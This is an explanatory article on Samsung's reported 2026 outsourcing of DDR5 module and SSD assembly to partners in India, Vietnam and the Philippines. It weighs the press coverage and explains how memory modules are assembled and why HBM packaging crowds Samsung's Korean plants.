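# Samsung's outsourcing of DDR5 memory module production in 2026

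## What Samsung was reported to have done in September 2026

In September 2026, trade and technology publications reported that Samsung Electronics was outsourcing additional production of DDR5 memory modules and solid-state drives (SSDs) to companies in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. DDR5 modules are small boards of working memory that plug into PCs and servers, while SSDs store files. They also reported that Samsung's own packaging plants in South Korea would concentrate on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors.

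The news came during a memory shortage. AI companies were buying very large quantities of memory, and prices were rising for everyone else. One outlet presented the move as a way to protect PC buyers, while most presented it as a way to make more memory for AI. Which account is more accurate depends partly on what an outside assembler can do.

### From wafer to module

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers and phones. It holds whatever the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. DDR5 is the current standard type of DRAM for PCs and data-centre servers. SSDs use a different kind of chip, NAND flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

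A factory makes memory chips on a wafer, a silicon disc that holds hundreds or thousands of identical circuits. A machine cuts the wafer into bare pieces of silicon called dies. A packaging plant encloses one or more dies in a case with electrical connections, so that the packaged chip can go onto a circuit board. A memory module is a small board with several DRAM chips and some supporting parts.

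TechInsights' *Samsung D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2025) shows these layers in a real product. The firm, which takes chips apart to study them, removed a package from a Samsung DDR5 server module and examined the die inside. Each die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, so 48 gigabytes of memory requires sixteen dies.

In the front end of chip production, chipmakers form circuits on wafers in a fabrication plant. The back end covers the remaining steps, which are cutting the wafers into dies, packaging and testing them and, for modules, soldering the chips to a board and testing the result. Chipmakers often hire other companies, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), for back-end work. An OSAT works on dies its customer supplies rather than making its own.

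HBM is also DRAM, but its makers stack several dies and mount the stack beside an AI processor, which can then access its data very quickly. HBM and DDR memory come off the same production lines, according to ITdaily's *Samsung considers shifting production from HBM to DDR after extreme price increases*, so the two compete for wafers. The September reports were about space in the back end, where the two also compete because stacking dies takes specialised packaging equipment and room to house it.

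### The reports of 16 to 19 September

The story goes back to The Elec, a South Korean electronics trade publication. Two of the later articles link to the same piece on its website, and three of them name the same three partner companies. Because the outlets are largely repeating one report, their agreement is weak evidence.

On 16 September, Hsiao (2026) reported in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that Samsung was handing the growth in its commodity module business to outside assemblers, in *Samsung reportedly pushes conventional memory modules to partners in Vietnam and India*. *三星电子据报将新增DDR5内存模组产能全部交由外包*, a brief item published the same day by the Chinese business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), was more specific. It reported that OSAT partners would provide all of the added capacity for conventional modules, chiefly DDR5 modules and SSDs for PCs, laptops and servers. Farooqui (2026) covered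 the story for SamMobile, a news site about Samsung products, in *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM*.

A day later, Dexter (2026) summarised SamMobile's report for the Russian site iXBT in *Память Samsung, но не от Samsung* ("Samsung memory, but not from Samsung"). Dexter wrote that Samsung had already asked its partners to expand their lines faster and invest more. Дорошенко reported much the same facts on the Ukrainian site gagadget, under the far stronger headline *Samsung позбувається DDR5* ("Samsung is getting rid of DDR5").

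On 18 September, Ubergizmo's *Samsung Offloads DDR5 Module Output To Shield PC Market From AI Shortages* (2026) gave details of the partners' plants. On 19 September, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar's *Samsung is betting suppliers can handle conventional memory* that Samsung was following Micron, the American memory maker, towards higher-value products.

| Date | Source | How settled the plan appears | Reason given |
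|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Hsiao, DIGITIMES | "reportedly" | HBM has filled Samsung's packaging space |
| 16 September | 钛媒体 | a plan, "reportedly" | Samsung's own capacity goes to HBM and other high-value products |
| 16 September | Farooqui, SamMobile | "may" | making more expensive HBM |
| 17 September | Dexter, iXBT | an intention, with requests to partners already made | more HBM and other high-margin products |
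| 17 September | Дорошенко, gagadget | decided | more HBM, and catching up with the rival memory maker SK Hynix |
| 18 September | Ubergizmo | decided | shielding the PC market, and concentrating Korean plants on HBM |
| 19 September | Udinmwen, TechRadar | "could" in one headline, "is pushing" in another | HBM demand uses up factory space |

Within two days, the wording of the coverage changed from "reportedly" and "may" to "has decided", though no new evidence accounts for the change. Ubergizmo links to The Elec as its source for "has decided". TechRadar published a single article under both tentative and definite headlines.

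A more important difference is whether the partners would take on only additional production or also some of Samsung's existing work. Hsiao and 钛媒体 wrote about growth, so on their account Samsung could keep its current module lines while its partners build additional ones. Dexter wrote that Samsung would use freed-up capacity for HBM, which implies giving up some existing work. Ubergizmo reported that Samsung was moving DDR5 assembly and testing machinery from its Onyang campus to a partner in the Philippines, which fits Dexter's version. The partners are probably getting both the growth and some of the existing work, but neither Dexter nor Ubergizmo gives a figure for how much existing work is moving.

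The evidence for the SSD half of the plan is thin. 钛媒体, Ubergizmo and Udinmwen include the drives, while Dexter and Дорошенко write only about DDR5 modules. Ubergizmo's list of what each of the three partners is doing for Samsung includes only work on memory modules or DDR5.

### What stayed with Samsung

Several headlines omitted the word "module". "DDR5 production" can mean either making the chips or soldering finished chips to a board, so a reader of Дорошенко's headline might think Samsung was leaving the DDR5 business altogether. The article describes a much smaller change, in which contractors take over production of standard modules.

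Samsung was expanding its own DRAM chip production at the time. In July, *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had shut an older flash memory factory on its Hwaseong campus in South Korea and was expanding DRAM production there. Chen expected capacity for general-purpose DRAM, the kind used in DDR5, to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD* had earlier reported that Samsung intended to favour DRAM over flash at Hwaseong and at Pyeongtaek, another Korean site. In August, the market research firm TrendForce reported that Samsung was also adding general-purpose DRAM capacity in idle cleanroom space at Hwaseong and a new line at Pyeongtaek for the DRAM used in its latest HBM. Samsung would have had little use for the extra general-purpose capacity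 if it had meant to outsource production of its DDR5 chips.

It is less clear how much of the back-end work Samsung is outsourcing. The simplest reading is that the work consists of soldering chips to module boards. But the Philippine partner, SFA Semicon, is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, and in that industry "assembly and testing" machinery can include equipment for packaging the chips themselves.

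钛媒体 and Dexter both list servers alongside PCs and laptops as uses for the modules, and there is reason to think that servers account for most of the growth. Samsung's *optimized ddr5 dimm solutions powering leading edge server memory modules*, a promotional article about the power-management chips on DDR5 modules, describes a PC market in which the number of modules has limited room to rise. Laptop makers increasingly prefer a low-power type of DRAM that they solder directly to the main board, so those laptops need no modules. The article promotes parts for server modules, which gives Samsung a reason to emphasize servers. Still, it is the company's own description of where demand for modules lies, and it casts some doubt on the idea that Samsung would add module capacity chiefly for PCs.

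### Protection for PC buyers, or room for AI memory

Ubergizmo was the only one of these outlets to give protecting PC buyers as a motive. Its account of the plan begins "Trying to shield the PC Market from this shortage", but it does not attribute that aim to anyone at Samsung or describe any measure that would serve it, such as setting modules aside for PC makers. Later, the article attributes the change to Samsung's wish to concentrate its Korean plants on HBM.

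Ubergizmo argues that outsourcing will not bring prices down but will make it harder for them to go up, since supply could then follow demand. Whether that prediction comes true would not show whether Samsung intended the effect. Ubergizmo was also careless with at least one fact. It wrote on 18 September that Samsung had started building a new HBM plant at Onyang. *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026) had reported in July that the groundbreaking was still some months off, and *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026) reported that it took place on 12 November.

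The other writers all link the move to HBM. Hsiao attributes it to a lack of space, because HBM has taken over Samsung's packaging plants and the growth in modules has to go elsewhere. Farooqui and Dexter put more weight on money, since HBM is the more expensive product.

Other reporting from the same months supports a lack of space as the reason for the outsourcing. On 15 September, Tsai (2026) reported in *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM* that Samsung was gradually ending work on Exynos chips, the phone processors it designs, at another of its Korean packaging plants and reusing the equipment for HBM. Modules were therefore not the only product being displaced. The new building at Onyang will not ease the shortage soon, because Lee gives June 2028 as the start of operations, a year earlier than Samsung first planned.

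HBM earned more than DDR5 when the AI boom began, and ITdaily describes manufacturers giving up DDR4 and then DDR5 capacity for that reason. But the shortage then pushed up the price of ordinary memory, which complicates the profit explanation. In December 2025, Han and Kuo's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits* reported that Samsung was reallocating capacity towards DDR5 server modules, which freed about 80,000 DRAM wafers a month. By July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, Samsung and SK Hynix were giving their flexible DRAM capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory, while maintaining the HBM volumes they had already promised customers.

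If that is right, Samsung had good reason in September to want more DDR5 modules, especially for servers, but too little space at home to assemble them. Those two facts would explain sending the additional work to outside assemblers, even if Samsung had no special concern for PC buyers and no wish to abandon DDR5. This is an inference from several reports, some based on unnamed sources, but it fits more of the evidence than either of those two motives.

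### No confirmation from Samsung

Samsung is not known to have publicly confirmed the plan or stated its aim. Ubergizmo, Dexter, Дорошенко and 钛媒体 quote no Samsung executive or spokesperson, and any sources they cite are The Elec, SamMobile or unspecified South Korean sources. "Shielding the PC market" is therefore Ubergizmo's interpretation of what Samsung was doing. The HBM motive is also an interpretation, but it has much better support.

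An earlier report about Samsung's production shows why confirmation matters. In December 2025, reports spread that Samsung would stop making SATA SSDs, consumer drives that use an older type of connection. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Denies Plans to Halt Consumer SATA III SSDs* (2025) traced some of these reports through a South Korean outlet to the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead. Samsung said it had no such plans at the time.

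The September report is better supported than that rumour was, because part of it concerns work that the partners had already begun. Dexter wrote that Dreamtech was mass-producing DDR5 modules in India, and Ubergizmo dates Hanyang Digitech's spending on automation in Vietnam to the first half of the year. Two claims are less certain, and only Samsung could confirm them. They are that all further growth in modules will go to outside companies and that Samsung has pressed those companies to hurry.

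## How a DDR5 module is made, and which steps moved

A typical 16-gigabyte DDR5 module for a desktop PC carries eight DRAM chips, each holding 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. After Samsung finishes the wafers, someone has to package and test the chips, solder them to a board and test the complete module.

Samsung is outsourcing part of each of these jobs. Contractors in India and Vietnam assemble modules. SFA Semicon is taking on chip testing at its Philippine plant and chip packaging at a plant in South Korea. Samsung still makes the wafers.

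### From wafer to tested chip

Testing begins before the factory cuts the wafer into dies. SK hynix's guide to packaging and testing describes a card with many fine needles that touch the dies' contact pads and carry test signals to them. The factory first measures basic electrical properties. It then stresses the wafer with heat and voltage, a step called burn-in, so that weak dies fail in the factory rather than early in a customer's use.

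The factory can often repair a die that has a few bad memory cells by replacing them with spare cells built into every die. In an example from SK hynix, a 256-bit memory with one bad bit becomes fit for sale once a spare cell replaces that bit. Repair increases the number of usable dies from each wafer. A module assembler has no equivalent step, because it starts with finished chips.

Packaging follows. SK hynix sets out eight steps for conventional packages in a companion guide, and Samsung's process for DDR5 is probably much the same:

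1. A grinding wheel thins the wafer from the back, to about 200 to 250 micrometres for a package with one die. Polishing then smooths the surface, since a rough one cracks more easily.
2. A diamond-edged blade or a laser cuts the wafer into dies.
3. A machine picks up the dies that passed the wafer test and glues each one to a package substrate, the thin layered board that will connect it to the outside.
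4. Fine metal wires, usually gold, connect the die to the substrate. In an alternative method with better electrical properties, small bumps on the die connect to the substrate directly.
5. A mould encloses the die in epoxy resin.
6. A laser or ink marks the package with the product type and the maker.
7. Solder balls go onto the underside, where they will later join the chip to the module board.
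8. A blade cuts the strip of finished substrates into separate packages.

Any of these steps can damage a good die, so the factory tests again. It puts each chip in a socket, burns it in a second time, and checks its speed and functions at different temperatures. A hot test runs at least 10% above the highest temperature in the chip's specification. The final check is a visual inspection for cracks and for squashed or missing solder balls. A missing ball might leave the module with a dead connection, and replacing the chip after soldering would take far more work.

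### The chip work that SFA Semicon is taking over

Ubergizmo reported that "assembly and testing machinery" was going from Onyang to the Philippines, but did not make clear whether Samsung was outsourcing any chip packaging. On 1 September, about two weeks before the wider coverage, *SFA Semicon Co., Ltd. to Benefit from SamsungElectronics’ DDR5 Outsourcing* (Shin, 2026) had reported that packaging equipment from Onyang had begun moving to SFA Semicon's Plant 1 in South Korea, and that test equipment was going to the company's Philippine subsidiary in four phases.

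Shin's source was Lee Dong-ju, an analyst at the South Korean brokerage SK Securities. Lee's report mainly forecasts SFA Semicon's profits and is not confirmation from Samsung. But it specifies which machines are going where, and it appeared too early to have repeated the mid-September articles.

If Lee is right, the outsourcing involves much more than soldering chips to boards. It also includes existing work, because Samsung is giving up machines it had been using. The outsourced packaging was still at an early stage in September, however, as Lee expected mass production to start in the fourth quarter.

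According to Shin, the Philippine plant already carries out final testing and module production for the general-purpose memory in servers and PCs. It can therefore test a DDR5 chip and solder it to a module on the same site. Plant 1 in South Korea had concentrated on memory for mobile devices, so packaging DDR5 there is more of a change.

Samsung is lending SFA Semicon the machines free of charge, which lets Samsung clear floor space at Onyang. Moving testers from one country to another does not in itself increase total test capacity, but Shin reports that the Philippine subsidiary is also expanding its own.

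### The other parts on the board

The 16-gigabyte module has eight memory chips, a few support chips, many tiny capacitors and resistors, and a row of gold-plated contacts along one edge.

The power management chip converts power from the computer's main board into the voltages that the module's other chips need. In DDR4, the previous generation, the main board did this conversion. Samsung's *Optimized DDR5 DIMM Solutions* explains that JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, required DDR5 modules to carry their own power chip. The converted power travels a shorter distance as a result, which reduces losses and electrical noise. The assembler also has another active component to obtain, place and test.

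The identification hub, or SPD hub (for "serial presence detect"), stores the module's working parameters, such as its timings, which the computer reads when it starts up. In DDR5 the hub also links the processor to the other support chips on the module. It often includes a temperature sensor, although this is optional on PC modules, according to a Micron white paper. A computer can use the readings to speed up its fans before heat forces the memory to slow down.

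Server modules also have a registering clock driver, a chip that receives the timing signal, commands and addresses from the processor and passes them on to the memory chips. Without it, a processor would have trouble sending clean signals to the many chips on a server module. Rambus' *Complete Guide to DDR5 Chipsets* lists the driver as a standard part of server modules, along with a power chip, an identification hub and two separate temperature sensors.

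Slower PC modules need no clock driver. At 6,400 million data transfers per second (MT/s) and above, JEDEC requires a simpler one that renews only the timing signal. Rambus' *DDR5 Client DIMM Chipset* lists this part for faster desktop and laptop modules, at up to 9,600 MT/s.

| | Desktop module (UDIMM) | Laptop module (SODIMM) | Server module (RDIMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | full length | shorter | full length |
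| Power chip | three main power channels | three main power channels | four main power channels, higher capacity |
| Temperature sensing | optional, in the hub | optional, in the hub | in the hub, plus two separate sensors |
| Clock driver | from 6,400 MT/s, timing signal only | from 6,400 MT/s, timing signal only | always, for timing, commands and addresses |
| Error correction across the module | usually none | usually none | standard |

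Error correction adds DRAM chips to a server module. The server module in Micron's datasheet transfers 80 bits at a time, compared with 64 for an ordinary PC module. If each chip supplies 8 bits, the server module needs ten chips for every eight on the PC module. The two extra chips hold information for detecting and correcting errors, so a server module of this kind uses 25% more DRAM than a PC module with the same usable capacity.

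### Soldering the chips to the board

Module makers use surface-mount assembly, in which every part sits on pads on the surface of the board. The boards arrive joined in panels. Hardware Secrets' *Kingmax Factory Tour in Hsin Chu, Taiwan*, an older account, describes panels of nine boards. The line at V-Color, a Taiwanese module maker, produces five modules at a time.

In *We visited V-Color in Taiwan to get an inside look*, Burke followed the process there for the hardware review site Gamers Nexus. A machine first applies solder paste to the pads. Placement machines then set small components from reels onto the paste, followed by the memory chips. A camera checks the position before and after each movement. The panel passes through ovens, the hottest at 260 °C, where the paste melts and fixes the parts in place. A cutting machine then separates the five modules.

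A screen on the V-Color line showed an assembly time of 38.68 seconds per board. The line was processing 70 boards an hour, each with about 50 parts. One operator could largely run the room, which held two such lines.

Better placement machines can make a line much faster. Evertiq's *A happy customer for Assembléon* describes how STEC, an American company with a factory in Malaysia, re-equipped its module lines after 2006. Each old line had produced just under 10,000 modules a week. Each new one produced nearly 70,000, or about one every nine seconds if the line never stops. The article comes from the company that sold STEC the machines, so it describes a favourable case. It is still good evidence that an assembler can increase its output several times over by buying equipment, if it can get enough memory chips.

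### Finding faulty modules

Soldering can leave a part misaligned, a joint with too little solder to conduct, or excess solder connecting two neighbouring pads. Cameras find many of these faults on the production line. At the American module maker Kingston, AnandTech saw a machine inspect the soldering on every board and remove suspect boards for further testing.

Manufacturers use X-ray machines to check the solder balls underneath a memory chip for gaps and unwanted connections, because the chip hides these joints from cameras. Burke's account of V-Color mentions no X-ray inspection, so some module makers may depend on electrical tests to find such faults.

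Those tests start when the factory programs the identification hub. In Hardware Secrets' *Kingston Factory Tour in Fountain Valley, CA, USA*, which predates DDR5, a mechanical arm places modules in a machine that programs the identification chip and runs a quick test on up to four at once. The arm then plugs each module into a real motherboard for a full test at a controlled temperature. This test can reveal faults that appear only when the whole module is working.

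V-Color puts every module through another burn-in, on more than 200 test stations built from ordinary PC parts. Modules of up to 8 gigabytes spend an hour there and larger ones an hour and a half. Burn-in for the 16-gigabyte module in the example would take about 140 times as long as assembling a board, which takes 38.68 seconds. If each "board" on the V-Color screen is a single module, a line making 70 an hour would keep 105 test stations busy. V-Color sells memory to enthusiasts who run it faster than its standard speed, so a contractor making ordinary modules may test for less time. Even so, a company that adds a soldering line may also need much more test equipment.

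The type of module affects the testing too. Laptop modules need a different socket but otherwise go through much the same checks as desktop modules. A server module usually has more memory to write and read back, and the factory also has to check its clock driver and error correction. The change to DDR5 had already made testing slower. Asia Business Daily reported that the new standard was expected to increase the test time per product, and also to raise the price of each module because modules had more components.

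Most faults at this stage should come from the board work, since the memory chips have already passed their own tests. Technicians at V-Color can resolder a misaligned part or send the module through an oven again. If the board is beyond repair, they move the DRAM chips to another module.

### Why board assembly is easy to hand over

Samsung's partner Dreamtech is doing this board work in India, and another partner, Hanyang Digitech, is doing it in Vietnam, according to Dexter. Ubergizmo describes surface-mount assembly as a mature process that subcontractors can easily do on a large scale. HBM, by contrast, requires vertical stacking and careful heat control, and Samsung keeps that work in its own plants.

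The equipment for surface-mount work is easy to find, and it can be used in places with nothing like the facilities of a wafer plant. Binghamton University's *Electronics Assembly* lists the machines in an American university laboratory, including a paste printer, a placement machine accurate to 27 micrometres, a three-dimensional optical inspection machine and a reflow oven, which melts the paste. The printer can switch products in under two minutes. V-Color's factory is on an upper floor of an older building that also contains offices and homes.

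Assemblers can also work from public specifications. JEDEC's published standards for DDR5 desktop and server modules include reference designs for the circuit boards and specify the labels and the contents of the identification chip. Samsung can give a contractor tested chips and a board design without revealing how it makes the DRAM.

Companies that assemble other electronics already have many of the skills needed to make memory modules. Komachine, a directory of Korean manufacturers, describes Hanyang Digitech as a maker of internet telephones as well as memory modules. Dreamtech had planned to make medical sensors at its Indian factory.

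Assembly probably adds little to a module's value compared with the DRAM. V-Color rescues chips from ruined boards, which suggests this is true, because the labour would not be worthwhile if the chips were cheap relative to the rest of the module. Samsung therefore gives up a fairly small share of the product's value when it pays another company to do the soldering, and that share is even smaller during a shortage, when DRAM prices are high.

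Assembling memory modules is easier than making or stacking chips, but it is still difficult. Evertiq's article calls memory modules "one of the most challenging of manufacturing environments" because so many parts must fit on a small board. Its author worked for a company that sold placement machines and had reason to stress the difficulty, but the point about crowded boards is sound. Much of the precision comes from the placement machines, which a contractor can buy.

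Chip packaging is harder to outsource because it involves bare dies and needs a longer series of specialised machines. That may be why Samsung gave this work to SFA Semicon, an established packaging company, and lent it the equipment.

### Assembling SSDs

An SSD goes through much the same board assembly as a memory module. Its main parts are flash memory chips and a controller, which manages where the drive stores data, and some drives also have a DRAM chip. After soldering, the factory loads the controller's software and tests the drive by writing data and reading it back. Burke found that V-Color could make both memory modules and SSDs, and that it tested products in an oven at 98 °C for endurance and stability. KED Global's *Dreamtech builds electronics, medical device factory in India* (2024) reported that Dreamtech expected to begin producing DRAM modules and SSDs there in the fourth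 quarter of that year. This makes it more believable that Samsung's outsourcing plan includes SSDs, but it does not show that Samsung had ordered any drives from Dreamtech by September 2026.

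## Why high-bandwidth memory takes over Samsung's packaging plants

Each of the eight DDR5 chips on a 16-gigabyte desktop module contains a single die, while an HBM package contains a stack of them. Samsung's HBM4, the generation it was mass-producing in 2026, has twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which manages data transfer between the memory and the AI processor. It holds 36 gigabytes, more than two such desktop modules, in a package that Samsung describes as about 1 to 2 square centimetres and 1 millimetre thick. It exchanges 2,048 bits at a time with the processor, compared with 64 for an ordinary PC module.

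HBM fits so much into a small package that its back-end work is slower and riskier than DDR5's. As Samsung made more HBM, this work took over space and equipment previously used for other products.

### Building the stack

HBM needs far more connections than the fine wires of an ordinary package could provide, so the factory runs them through the silicon. It etches narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with metal, usually copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power up and down the stack. The finished stack sits on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon whose wiring links the stack to the processor. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (Patooghy, 2025) reports that the thousands of fine connections in this arrangement give roughly ten times the bandwidth of memory outside the package.

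At first the vias reach only part of the way through the wafer. The factory fixes the wafer to a rigid support and grinds away its back until the metal appears. The finished dies are much thinner than those in a conventional package, which are 200 to 250 micrometres thick, because JEDEC limits the height of the whole stack. The limit was 720 micrometres up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and rose to 775 with HBM4, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026).

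A stack with sixteen DRAM dies has seventeen dies in all, so the limit leaves less than 46 micrometres for each die and the gap next to it. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that SK hynix had ground its DRAM wafers to 30 micrometres to meet the limit. Silicon that thin bends easily, and a warped die may not touch all the contacts on the die below.

Those contacts are micro-bumps, tiny metal bumps that join one die to the next. They have typically been about 40 micrometres apart. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* predicted that the spacing would move closer to 10 micrometres with HBM4, which needs many more connections in roughly the same area. Machines have to place each die more accurately when the bumps are closer together.

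The factory then bonds the dies and fills the gaps between them with an insulating material, which holds the stack together and helps heat escape. It tests the dies before stacking so that one bad die does not spoil the whole stack. It has to test again after stacking because bonding can damage a die or leave a connection open.

Heat makes high-bandwidth memory harder to package. A die in the middle of the stack has other dies above and below it, so its heat has further to travel. The hottest area is usually the part of the base die that exchanges data with the processor. The Korea Times (2026) described an SK hynix design that places heat-conducting silicon there, which the company said lowers resistance to heat flow by more than 30%. Samsung is developing its own heat-carrying structure, the Heat Path Block. According to TrendForce, both companies are testing these structures for HBM5,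 so future stacks may need more parts and assembly work.

### Samsung's film and SK hynix's liquid

Samsung bonds its dies with thermal compression and non-conductive film, or TC-NCF. A thin insulating film goes between one die and the next. A machine heats and presses the upper die, which softens the film and joins the micro-bumps to the contacts below, then repeats this with the next die. Samsung says its newer version, Advanced TC NCF, reduces air pockets, contamination and other defects by controlling temperature and pressure more precisely and using a better film.

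SK hynix used the same method until 2019, when it changed to mass reflow-molded underfill, or MR-MUF. This process heats the stack once to melt all the bumps, then fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound that hardens. SK hynix says the change also allowed up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry heat but no signals. According to TrendForce, the company says MR-MUF has about twice the thermal conductivity of the film method. These figures come from a competitor of Samsung, but heating the stack only once is a clear advantage.

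Thinner dies have reduced that advantage. For its 12-layer HBM3, SK hynix needed dies 40% thinner than in the 8-layer version, and they tended to warp. To hold each die in place before the main heating, SK hynix briefly heated it as it joined the stack. Like Samsung, SK hynix therefore has to process each die individually, though probably for less time. If so, Samsung needs more bonding machines, and more room for them, to make the same number of stacks.

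### The slow move to direct copper bonding

Both companies plan to eventually replace micro-bumps with hybrid bonding, which Samsung calls hybrid copper bonding. Copper pads on one die join directly to copper pads on the next, and the insulating surfaces around the pads bond too. Samsung says this bond provides both the electrical connection and the mechanical attachment. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) describes a thin layer of copper and insulation in place of solder and filler, which should let heat through more easily.

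In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Samsung claimed hybrid bonding allows stacks of 16 or more layers and cuts resistance to heat flow by over 20% compared with thermal compression. In 2024, Samsung had called the technique essential for such stacks, according to TrendForce.

The need for hybrid bonding has since become less urgent. Customers have mostly stayed with 12-die stacks, and JEDEC is discussing a height limit of about 900 to 1,000 micrometres for later generations, which would leave room for bumps. Hybrid bonding is also very difficult at scale. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) explains that the share of good bonds falls steeply as the machine places dies less accurately, and that small temperature changes or slight warping can upset the alignment. According to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*, SK hynix has verified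 a hybrid-bonded stack of twelve dies but was still trying to raise its yield enough for mass production.

TechNews, citing industry sources in South Korea, reported in *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) that Samsung might delay large-scale production of hybrid-bonded HBM until 2029 or 2030. A month later, Chiang warned in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (2026) that cost and process-control problems could delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5, the generation in which the industry had expected to introduce it.

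If those forecasts are right, Samsung will have to increase HBM output over the next two years mainly with thermal compression, and it cannot count on a new bonding method to relieve the pressure on its plants.

### Why yield matters so much

Yield is the share of products that come out good. Suppose one bad bond ruins a stack and each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. A stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die needs twelve steps, so its chance of being good is 0.99^12, or about 89%. With sixteen dies, it is about 85%.

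| Success rate of each bonding step | Good 12-die stacks | Good 16-die stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

These numbers are illustrative, not Samsung's actual yields. In a real factory, one badly adjusted machine can spoil many bonds in a row, while spare connections may save a stack with a small fault. The calculation also leaves out any problems before and after bonding.

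Taller stacks require more accurate work because each failure can waste more dies. A failed single-die DDR5 package wastes one die, while a failed 12-die HBM stack can waste twelve DRAM dies, a base die and the machine time spent on them. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a factory would have to start about 113 of these stacks to finish 100 good ones, and the failed stacks would use up roughly 150 DRAM dies.

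Yield also affects how much space Samsung needs. In the example, raising the yield of each step from 98% to 99% would give about 18% more good 16-die stacks from the same machines. Samsung can therefore increase its HBM output by improving yield as well as by taking over more floor space, and it is probably trying both because it needs large volumes soon.

### Why HBM needs more room than DDR5

The difference comes partly from the work each die requires. An HBM die needs much more preparation than a DDR5 die, and each attachment takes greater care, even though twelve DDR5 dies in separate packages need as many attachments as a 12-die HBM stack.

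The extra work starts with the wafer. Machines must mount it on a support, grind it extremely thin, expose the vias, add micro-bumps and remove the support without cracking the silicon. A bonding machine must then align each die to within a few micrometres and, in Samsung's process, hold it under heat and pressure. Other machines check the stack for defects and test it. The equipment takes up floor space, and a slow step needs several machines to keep up with the rest of the line.

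HBM also needs cleaner assembly space than DDR5. If sixteen DRAM dies and a base die are each 30 micrometres thick, a 775-micrometre stack has at most about 17 micrometres for each gap between dies. A speck of dust that would do no harm under a wire-bonded DDR5 chip could hold two HBM dies apart. Bonding therefore has to take place in a clean room with filtered air. Parts of an older assembly hall may need new air handling and other building work before Samsung can use them for HBM.

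Samsung's rivals face the same difficulties, but Samsung's plants also package the ordinary memory, flash storage and phone processors it sells. HBM could expand first into space those products occupied.

### Changes at Cheonan and Onyang

Samsung's two main packaging campuses, Cheonan and Onyang, are in the Chungcheong region south of Seoul. 이 (2026), in *'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*, an article in the Korean trade paper ETNews, describes how they had divided the work. Cheonan handled advanced processes such as wafer-level packaging, in which the factory packages chips before cutting the wafer apart. Onyang had spent 35 years assembling and testing ordinary memory, largely on older lines.

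Cheonan was thus the natural place for HBM, and Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, inspected the HBM back-end operations there in June 2026. Samsung was turning Exynos equipment over to HBM by September, as Tsai reported, and that equipment was also at Cheonan. Exynos processors also need fairly advanced packaging, which may be why Samsung could reuse some of the machines for HBM.

Samsung is making room at Onyang by clearing conventional lines, including the DDR5 equipment now going to SFA Semicon. *삼성, 국내는 HBM·해외는 범용 메모리···후공정 역할 재편* (신, 2026), an article in the Korean business outlet Newsway, describes the same division on a larger scale. Because its back-end capacity is limited, Samsung is concentrating HBM and advanced packaging in South Korea and spreading the final testing of ordinary memory to overseas sites, including Vietnam.

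It is less clear how many of Onyang's existing lines have already changed over. The removal of DDR5 equipment shows that the conversion has begun, but Samsung then has to prepare the room, install the new machines and bring their yield up to an acceptable level.

Samsung is also adding a building at Onyang, where it broke ground on a fifth line on 12 November. According to Lee, the line will have about 31,000 square metres of clean room on three floors, and the project will increase the campus's floor area from 270,000 to about 420,000 square metres. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'…HBM·파운드리 동시 강화* that the new line would stack, bond and inspect future generations of HBM. Lee Jae-yong said at the groundbreaking ceremony that the site "will become a leading hub for advanced HBM".

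Construction had started before the ceremony. 정 (2026), in *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인*, reported that the city of Asan, where the campus stands, approved the last permits on 26 August and that work began in September. By November, builders were laying the foundations. Ubergizmo was therefore probably right when it wrote on 18 September, almost two months before the official groundbreaking, that Samsung had started building the plant.

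The city said it had cut the permit process from the usual ten months or so to three, which would account for much of the year that Samsung has taken off its schedule. In July, Wang gave May 2029 as the target for mass production, but Samsung now aims to start operating the line in June 2028. The two dates may refer to different milestones, since a new line usually takes some time to reach full production after it starts operating.

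### What the 6 trillion and 46 trillion won cover

Lee and 박 both report that Samsung plans to spend 46 trillion won (roughly 35 billion US dollars) at Onyang, with 6 trillion won going to construction and 40 trillion won to equipment. Equipment accounts for 87% of the total, which suggests that HBM packaging needs many expensive machines.

The total may pay for more than the fifth line. Lee refers to new HBM production "lines" in the plural, and *Samsung Onyang* (Sean, 2026), an investment newsletter post, describes a plan for five lines that stack and test HBM, which would mean converting the four older lines as well. The Korean reports don't mention such a plan, and Sean could have misread the name "line 5". Given this uncertainty, it would be unsafe to treat the full 46 trillion won as the price of the new building and its contents.

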